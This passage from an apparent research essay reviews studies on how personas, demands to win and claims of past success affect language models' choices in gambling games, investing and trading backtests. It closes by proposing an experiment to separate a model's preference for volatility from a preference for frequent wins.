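Matching the expert's subject to the question had a smaller effect. An expert in the question's subject scored on average only 0.2 percentage points higher than an expert in a related subject, who scored 0.2 points higher than an expert in an unrelated one. On most tasks, the differences between these three were not significant. A reader who took the persona as good evidence about the author would expect a historian to do much worse at algebra than a mathematician.

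A sample of someone's work may be a stronger cue than a persona, as the buggy example programs were for Codex. Chat training might reduce this effect, since users often ask for help with poor code and want a good answer. Researchers could test this by giving a base model and its chat version the same flawed examples, presented once as earlier work by the same author and once as a user's work to improve. A chat model that infers competence from context should do worse only when the mistakes appear to be its own.

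Low-competence cues could affect accuracy even if expert cues do not. In the example above, the chat model is right 98.7% of the time by default, so an expert persona can add at most 1.3 percentage points. A persona under which the model is rewarded for mistakes could lower its accuracy by much more. This may be why personas in these studies seem to lower accuracy more easily than they raise it, and why finding no effect from expert personas doesn't prove that a model ignores claims about the author.

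### Fixed answers and luck

None of these experiments tests whether personas lead models to imitate lucky strategies. Exam answers are graded against a fixed key, so an answer that is correct once is correct every time. No option usually succeeds but occasionally causes a large loss. A misleading persona can at worst lower accuracy, which the studies would detect.

Expert personas also depend little on luck, since people rarely become known as experts in biology through one lucky guess. A null effect for such a persona is therefore little evidence about the effect of extreme-outcome labels.

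The financial questions in Xiao and colleagues' comparison come closer to testing outcomes, because the quality of financial advice can depend on later events. But the grader scored the advice as soon as the model wrote it. A risky recommendation with a clear explanation could have scored as well as a cautious one, and nobody checked which would have made more money.

An exam could measure a preference for risk with a small change to its scoring that penalized wrong answers and let the model decline to answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and declining earns 0. A model with a 60% chance of being right should decline, because answering loses 0.6 points on average. If an expert persona made the model answer such questions more often, its score would fall, but its accuracy, the usual measure, would rise.

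Reward training may also give less protection where luck matters. Suppose the graders during training liked a cautious investment portfolio and a bold one equally. The reward factor would then cancel, and the chat model would favor each portfolio as much as the base model does. If a persona such as a celebrated investor raised the base model's probability of recommending the bold portfolio from 20% to 50%, the chat model's would rise by the same amount. This could happen even if expert personas changed the model's accuracy on exam questions by less than one percentage point.

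## Language models that bet and invest

Gambling experiments come close to testing whether a prompt can make a model choose a bolder portfolio. A researcher can fix the odds, change only the prompt and count how often the model takes a risk. In most of these experiments, researchers told the model to aim for a win, not that a win had already happened.

### Demands to win

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six chat models $100 each in an investment game. The models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku. In each round, a model could stop and keep its money or invest some of it in one of three gambles.

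| Choice | Chance of a payout | Payout per dollar | Average result per dollar | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 100% | $1.00 | $0.00 | $0.00 |
| Low variance | 50% | $1.80 | −$0.10 | $0.90 |
| Middle variance | 25% | $3.60 | −$0.10 | $1.56 |
| High variance | 10% | $9.00 | −$0.10 | $2.70 |

These odds apply to the two open models, Llama and Gemma. For the other four models, the low- and high-variance gambles also had equal average losses. The best choice on average is to stop immediately.

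Some prompts told the models to maximise their reward, some told them to set their own target, some did both and some did neither. In 2,400 games for each type of prompt, telling the models to maximise their reward made no difference to how often they went bankrupt, which was about 19% of games. Telling them to set a target raised the bankruptcy rate to about 36% and the high-variance gamble's share of decisions from 26–32% to 38–42%.

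The effect of setting a target varied widely between models. It raised GPT-4o-mini's bankruptcy rate by 33 percentage points and Gemma's by 0.3. Gemini already chose the high-variance gamble 88% of the time without a target, while Claude chose it less than 2% of the time. The GPT models' shares of high-variance choices are unreliable because many of their replies were cut off before giving a decision, although the complete replies also shifted towards the high-variance gamble.

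A player with $100 can't reach a higher target by stopping. In a losing game, a bold bet is often the best chance of a large gain. A player who wants to turn $100 into $900 has a 10% chance if they stake everything on the high-variance gamble. Staking everything on the low-variance gamble each time would require four wins in a row, which has about a 6% chance. The experiment limited bets to between $10 and $70, so the models couldn't follow this exact plan, but the example shows why someone with a distant target might prefer higher variance. It doesn't explain everything the models did, because they also raised their targets during play in at least a quarter of the games in which the prompt asked for a target.

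Lee and colleagues also had the models play a slot machine that paid three times the bet 30% of the time and paid nothing otherwise. Each model played 3,200 games, half with fixed $10 bets and half with bets it could choose. Every model went bankrupt more often when it could choose its bets, with rates across models rising from 0–3% to 5–72%. In a follow-up with Llama, the bankruptcy rate was 5% when the model chose its bet once and 85% when it could change the bet every round, with the same $70 limit.

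When the models chose their own bets, five of the six lost between 9 and 11 cents per dollar staked, close to the 10 cents the odds imply. They lost more money than with fixed bets mostly because they bet more in total. Telling five of the models that the game loses money on average, and that stopping at once is best, cut the average gap in bankruptcy rates between chosen and fixed bets from 22 percentage points to 8. Llama still went bankrupt in 47% of its games with chosen bets.

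None of these prompts claimed that the player had succeeded. The closest was a worked example of an earlier game, in which the player bet either cautiously or more and more boldly. Lee and colleagues tested both versions of the example on five models, each with fixed bets and with bets the model chose. The version made a clear difference in only one of the ten comparisons, where Gemini's bankruptcy rate was 21% after the cautious example and 52% after the bold one. An error in the examples also made the bold player's results look somewhat more profitable than they were, so imitation alone may not explain even that difference.

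### What a claim of winning would predict

Bayes' rule gives a different prediction when the prompt claims that a gamble made money. Suppose earlier players of the investment game chose each of the four options equally often. Stopping never makes a profit, so the profitable rounds would all be gambles: 59% low-variance, 29% middle and 12% high-variance. A model that imitated those rounds would choose lower-variance gambles than the players did, but it would never stop, which is the best choice.

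If the prompt instead said that the player had made nine times their stake, only the high-variance gamble would fit, so the model could infer that the player had chosen it. A model asked to make a large gain might choose the same gamble, but it would do so because volatility may help it reach that goal.

### Playing as someone else

A persona can change how much a model earns even when the odds stay the same. In *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023) asked Vicuna-13B, an early open chat model, to play a two-armed slot machine while posing as someone aged 2, 4, 7, 13 or 20. For each age, the model played 2,000 ten-round games with each of six versions of the prompt.

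Older personas earned more up to the age of 20, after which age made no significant difference. Between 2 and 20, older personas also explored less and more often chose the arm with the higher estimated payout. Both arms had the same amount of random variation, and their average payouts usually differed by several times that amount, so a few pulls were normally enough to find the better arm. The experiment could therefore show that a persona affects learning, but not that it makes a model prefer lucky strategies.

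In studies of investing, the personas usually describe an attitude to risk or a way of life. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) assigned different risk appetites to GPT, Gemini and Llama models and gave them an investor questionnaire. Average risk scores rose from 9–11 for risk-averse personas to 34–39 for the most risk-seeking ones. The study also varied age, wealth and investing experience, but experienced investors are not necessarily successful. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025), models divided money between stocks and bonds according to detailed life stories. One story describes a software engineer who has won awards at hackathons, but it includes so many other details that the awards' effect on his investments is unknown.

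Reports of earlier results can also affect a model's choices. Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) found in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* that models tend to value a reward relative to the others on offer. Adding these comparisons to the prompt helped the models choose well among options they had already seen together, but made their choices worse when the options appeared in new combinations. For example, an option that pays $20 wins against one that pays $10, while an option that pays $30 loses against one that pays $40. A model that relied only on these wins and losses would choose $20 over $30. The word "winner" can mislead in the same way because it leaves out the size of the win and the strength of the competition.

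### Trading on past prices

Researchers usually test a trading strategy with a backtest, which calculates what the strategy would have earned on past prices. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, describe three ways a backtest can make a strategy look better than it is.

Survivorship bias enters when the test includes only companies that still exist or still belong to a stock index. A strategy that buys struggling companies will look good if every company in the data recovered. Li, Kim and colleagues cite estimates that survivorship bias overstates annual returns by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points. Look-ahead bias comes from using information that nobody had at the time. A researcher who tests on Tesla and Amazon has chosen shares already known to have risen, and a language model's training text may include what happened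 to them. Data-snooping bias comes from trying many strategies on the same prices and reporting only the best one.

Short tests make all of this worse, because luck has had less time to average out. Traders often measure performance by the Sharpe ratio, which is the return above that of a safe investment divided by the standard deviation of returns. If daily returns are independent, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio measured over $T$ years is about

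$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

After six months, the standard error of an annualized Sharpe ratio is about 1.4. If someone tried 20 unrelated strategies with no skill, the best would be expected to show a Sharpe ratio of about 2.6. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5, roughly that of holding a good stock in these tests, would need about 16 years for its measured ratio to be, on average, two standard errors above zero.

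FinMem, a trading agent built on a language model, gained 62% on Tesla shares over six months in 2022 and 2023, with a Sharpe ratio of 2.68, according to its developers. When Li, Kim and colleagues repeated the test on the same dates, FinMem gained 20% with GPT-4o-mini and 5% with GPT-4o, while Tesla shares fell by 20%. FinMem still beat the shares, but its gain varied so much between runs that a single result of this size is weak evidence of skill. The variation doesn't show that the developers searched through many strategies.

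Li, Kim and colleagues then ran longer tests covering 2004 to 2024. They used historical lists of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, and included companies that had since left the stock market. They chose shares from these lists either at random or for strong recent performance. The table compares FinMem and a second agent, FinAgent, with buying and holding the same shares.

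| Strategy | Random shares: annual return | Volatility | Sharpe ratio | Recent winners: annual return | Volatility | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 6.7% | 27.4% | 0.32 | 9.9% | 37.4% | 0.38 |
| FinMem | −0.1% | 21.2% | −0.25 | 3.6% | 28.1% | 0.03 |
| FinAgent | 4.5% | 26.4% | 0.09 | 14.0% | 30.6% | 0.10 |

On recent winners, FinAgent had a higher return and lower volatility than buying and holding, but a lower Sharpe ratio. This apparent contradiction is possible because the researchers averaged each measure separately over many shares and periods. A few very large gains can raise the average return even if the Sharpe ratio is poor in most cases. Li, Kim and colleagues conclude that buying and holding was significantly better than FinAgent, which fits the Sharpe ratios but not the average returns.

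The researchers also estimated each agent's alpha, the part of its return that its exposure to the market can't explain. FinAgent's alpha on recent winners was 6.6% a year, but the p-value was 0.35, so luck could easily account for it. They report alphas for two methods of choosing shares, and neither agent had a significant alpha with either method. Knowledge of later events from training text should have helped the agents, which makes their results look worse.

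These tests don't suggest that the agents were imitating bold investors. In both columns of the table, their returns were less volatile than buy-and-hold returns, probably in part because the agents sometimes held cash. They gained too little when the market rose and lost heavily when it fell. FinMem also traded so often that its commissions, relative to its capital, were five to nine times FinAgent's. Poor timing and trading costs can explain the low returns without any preference for lucky strategies. The researchers also didn't vary whether the prompt described the investor as successful.

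### Live trading

A live test avoids look-ahead bias because the prices don't exist yet when the model decides. *AI-Trader* (2025) tested agents on American shares, Chinese shares and cryptocurrencies. Most earned poor returns and managed risk badly, and their results depended strongly on market conditions. *StockBench* (2025), which used several months of prices from after the models were trained, found that models that did well on financial exam questions did not necessarily trade well.

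Live records are still short. *When Agents Trade* (2025) describes a benchmark that had been running for two months, and an annualized Sharpe ratio estimated from two months of returns has a standard error of about 2.4. A public ranking of many agents adds selection bias, because the leader after two months has probably been unusually lucky, even if it is also skilled.

*LiveTradeBench* (2025) adds bets on Polymarket, a site where people trade on the outcomes of events such as elections. Skill may be easier to detect in these bets because a researcher can check the agent's probabilities across many separate bets as well as its profit. If an agent assigns 70% to each of 100 independent events and its probabilities are accurate, about 70 of them should happen, regardless of its profit. None of these benchmarks isolates the effect of telling an agent that it is a successful trader.

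### Good decisions and lucky ones

Outcome bias means judging a decision by its result instead of by what the person could have known when they made it. Considering the result is a mistake when the odds are already known, or when people give one result too much weight. But if nobody knows how good a trading strategy is, a profit is some evidence in its favour.

*Lessons from Luck* (2026) studies agents that write notes on their own work and read them before the next task. It uses 256 invented worlds, each with a recurring task and two tools whose reliability is recorded. In a scripted earlier run, the agent uses either the better or the worse tool, and the researchers decide whether it succeeds. The model writes a lesson from the run, and a new session of the same model reads the lesson and chooses a tool.

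One chance failure should rarely change that choice. If a tool has worked 80 times out of 100 and its alternative 60 times, another failure lowers the first tool's success rate only to about 79%. *Lessons from Luck* found that adding three sentences about decision quality to the instructions for writing the lesson lowered the rate of choosing the worse tool after a chance failure to 7.5%. This suggests that models don't always separate luck from quality on their own, but that a prompt can help.

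Knowing a result can also make it seem to have been predictable, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Malberg and colleagues tested for this by asking models to estimate what independent evaluators would guess for some quantity, with or without its true value in the prompt. The evaluators didn't know the true value, so including it should not have changed the models' estimates. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) compares ordinary forecasts with attempts to reconstruct a forecast after learning the outcome, with and without an instruction to ignore the outcome. The comparison matters for success prompts because, if the words "this trade made money" influence a model even when it should ignore them, it may underestimate how risky the trade was.

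In *Talent or Luck?*, Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) tested how language models explain success and failure. They wrote 400 templates about someone succeeding or failing at something, such as a maths competition, and had three models choose between effort, ability, task difficulty and luck as the explanation. The two larger models, Qwen 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, relied most on effort. The smallest, Aya Expanse 8B, favoured difficulty and luck for both successes and failures.

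The models' explanations also changed with the person's name, gender, nationality, race or religion, which suggests that they depended partly on stereotypes. But the templates don't include the odds of success, so no answer is correct, as Raj and colleagues acknowledge. A better test would include them. If 10,000 fund managers each have an even chance of beating the market in any year, about ten of them will beat it ten years in a row by luck. A model given these numbers should attribute such a record to luck.

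### An experiment on claims of success

No published experiment appears to vary a claim of success while measuring both the average return and the variance of a model's choices. Two simple games would be enough, each offering the same steady option and one volatile option.

| Option | Chance of a gain | Gain | Loss otherwise | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 60% | $20 | $15 | $6 | $17 |
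| Long shot | 20% | $90 | $30 | −$6 | $48 |
| Frequent winner | 90% | $10 | $150 | −$6 | $48 |

Both games offer the same steady option. The alternative is the long shot in the first game and the frequent winner in the second. These two volatile options have the same average and standard deviation, but the long shot seldom makes money and the frequent winner usually does. Using both games would show whether a prompt makes a model seek volatility or just frequent wins.

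The prompt would be a record of one round, ending just before the player's choice. One version would have no label, and another would have a neutral sentence, such as one giving the day of the week. The trait label would state that the player has one of the highest average profits over 1,000 rounds. The outcome label would state that the player made a profit in this round, and the extreme-outcome label would state that the player made the largest profit possible in this round. A separate prompt would state that the player needs to make a profit, to distinguish the effect of a demand from that of a claim.

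If the model treats the outcome label as evidence, Bayes' rule predicts how far its choice should move. In the first game, a profit is three times as likely with the steady option as with the long shot, so the label should triple the odds of the steady choice. In the second, a profit is 1.5 times as likely with the frequent winner as with the steady option, so the label should multiply the odds of the steady choice by two thirds. A model that chose both options equally often without the label would, with it, choose the steady option 75% of the time in the first game and 40% in the second. Its average return would rise from zero to $3 in the first game and fall from zero to −$1.20 in the second.

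Other explanations predict different patterns:

| If the model… | Outcome label, first game | Outcome label, second game | Extreme label, first game | Extreme label, second game | Trait label, both games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| treats the label as evidence | more steady | more frequent winner | long shot | steady | steady |
| takes the label as an order to play well | more steady | more steady | more steady | more steady | more steady |
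| associates success with boldness | more long shot | more frequent winner | more long shot | more frequent winner | more volatile |
| makes no use of the label | no change | no change | no change | no change | no change |

Demanding a profit should have a stronger effect than claiming one. A player who only wants to finish ahead should always choose the steady option in the first game and the frequent winner in the second, whereas a claim of profit only changes how likely each choice is.

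The researchers would give the same prompts to base models and to the chat models made from them. If chat training makes models treat labels as instructions, the base models' choices should match the first row of the table and the chat models' choices the second. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) provides a way to measure these choices. It states each asset's average return and standard deviation and measures preferences from the model's scores for the possible answers, so the researchers wouldn't have to estimate every preference from repeated samples.

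Because the odds are known, nobody needs to play the rounds out. If the model chooses the volatile option with probability $q$, the average return and variance are

$$6 - 12q \qquad \text{and} \qquad 294(1-q) + 2304q + 144q(1-q).$$

If researchers can see only a model's final answers, about 400 answers per prompt would usually be enough to detect a change from 50% to 40%. They should also vary the wording and the order of the options, in case the model tends to pick the first one.

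Stating the odds makes the predictions exact, but it also lets a capable model calculate the better option and ignore the outcome label. A second experiment could leave the odds out of the prompt and train small base models on invented records of the first game, in which players choose each option equally often. One set of records would be complete, one would leave out most losses, and one would describe each long-shot win ten times as often as each steady win. As in the earlier example of selective reporting, models prompted with the outcome label should make three steady choices for every long shot if they were trained on either of the first two sets, and three for every ten long shots if they were trained on the third. Training copies of these models to follow instructions would then show how much of the effect remains in a chat model.
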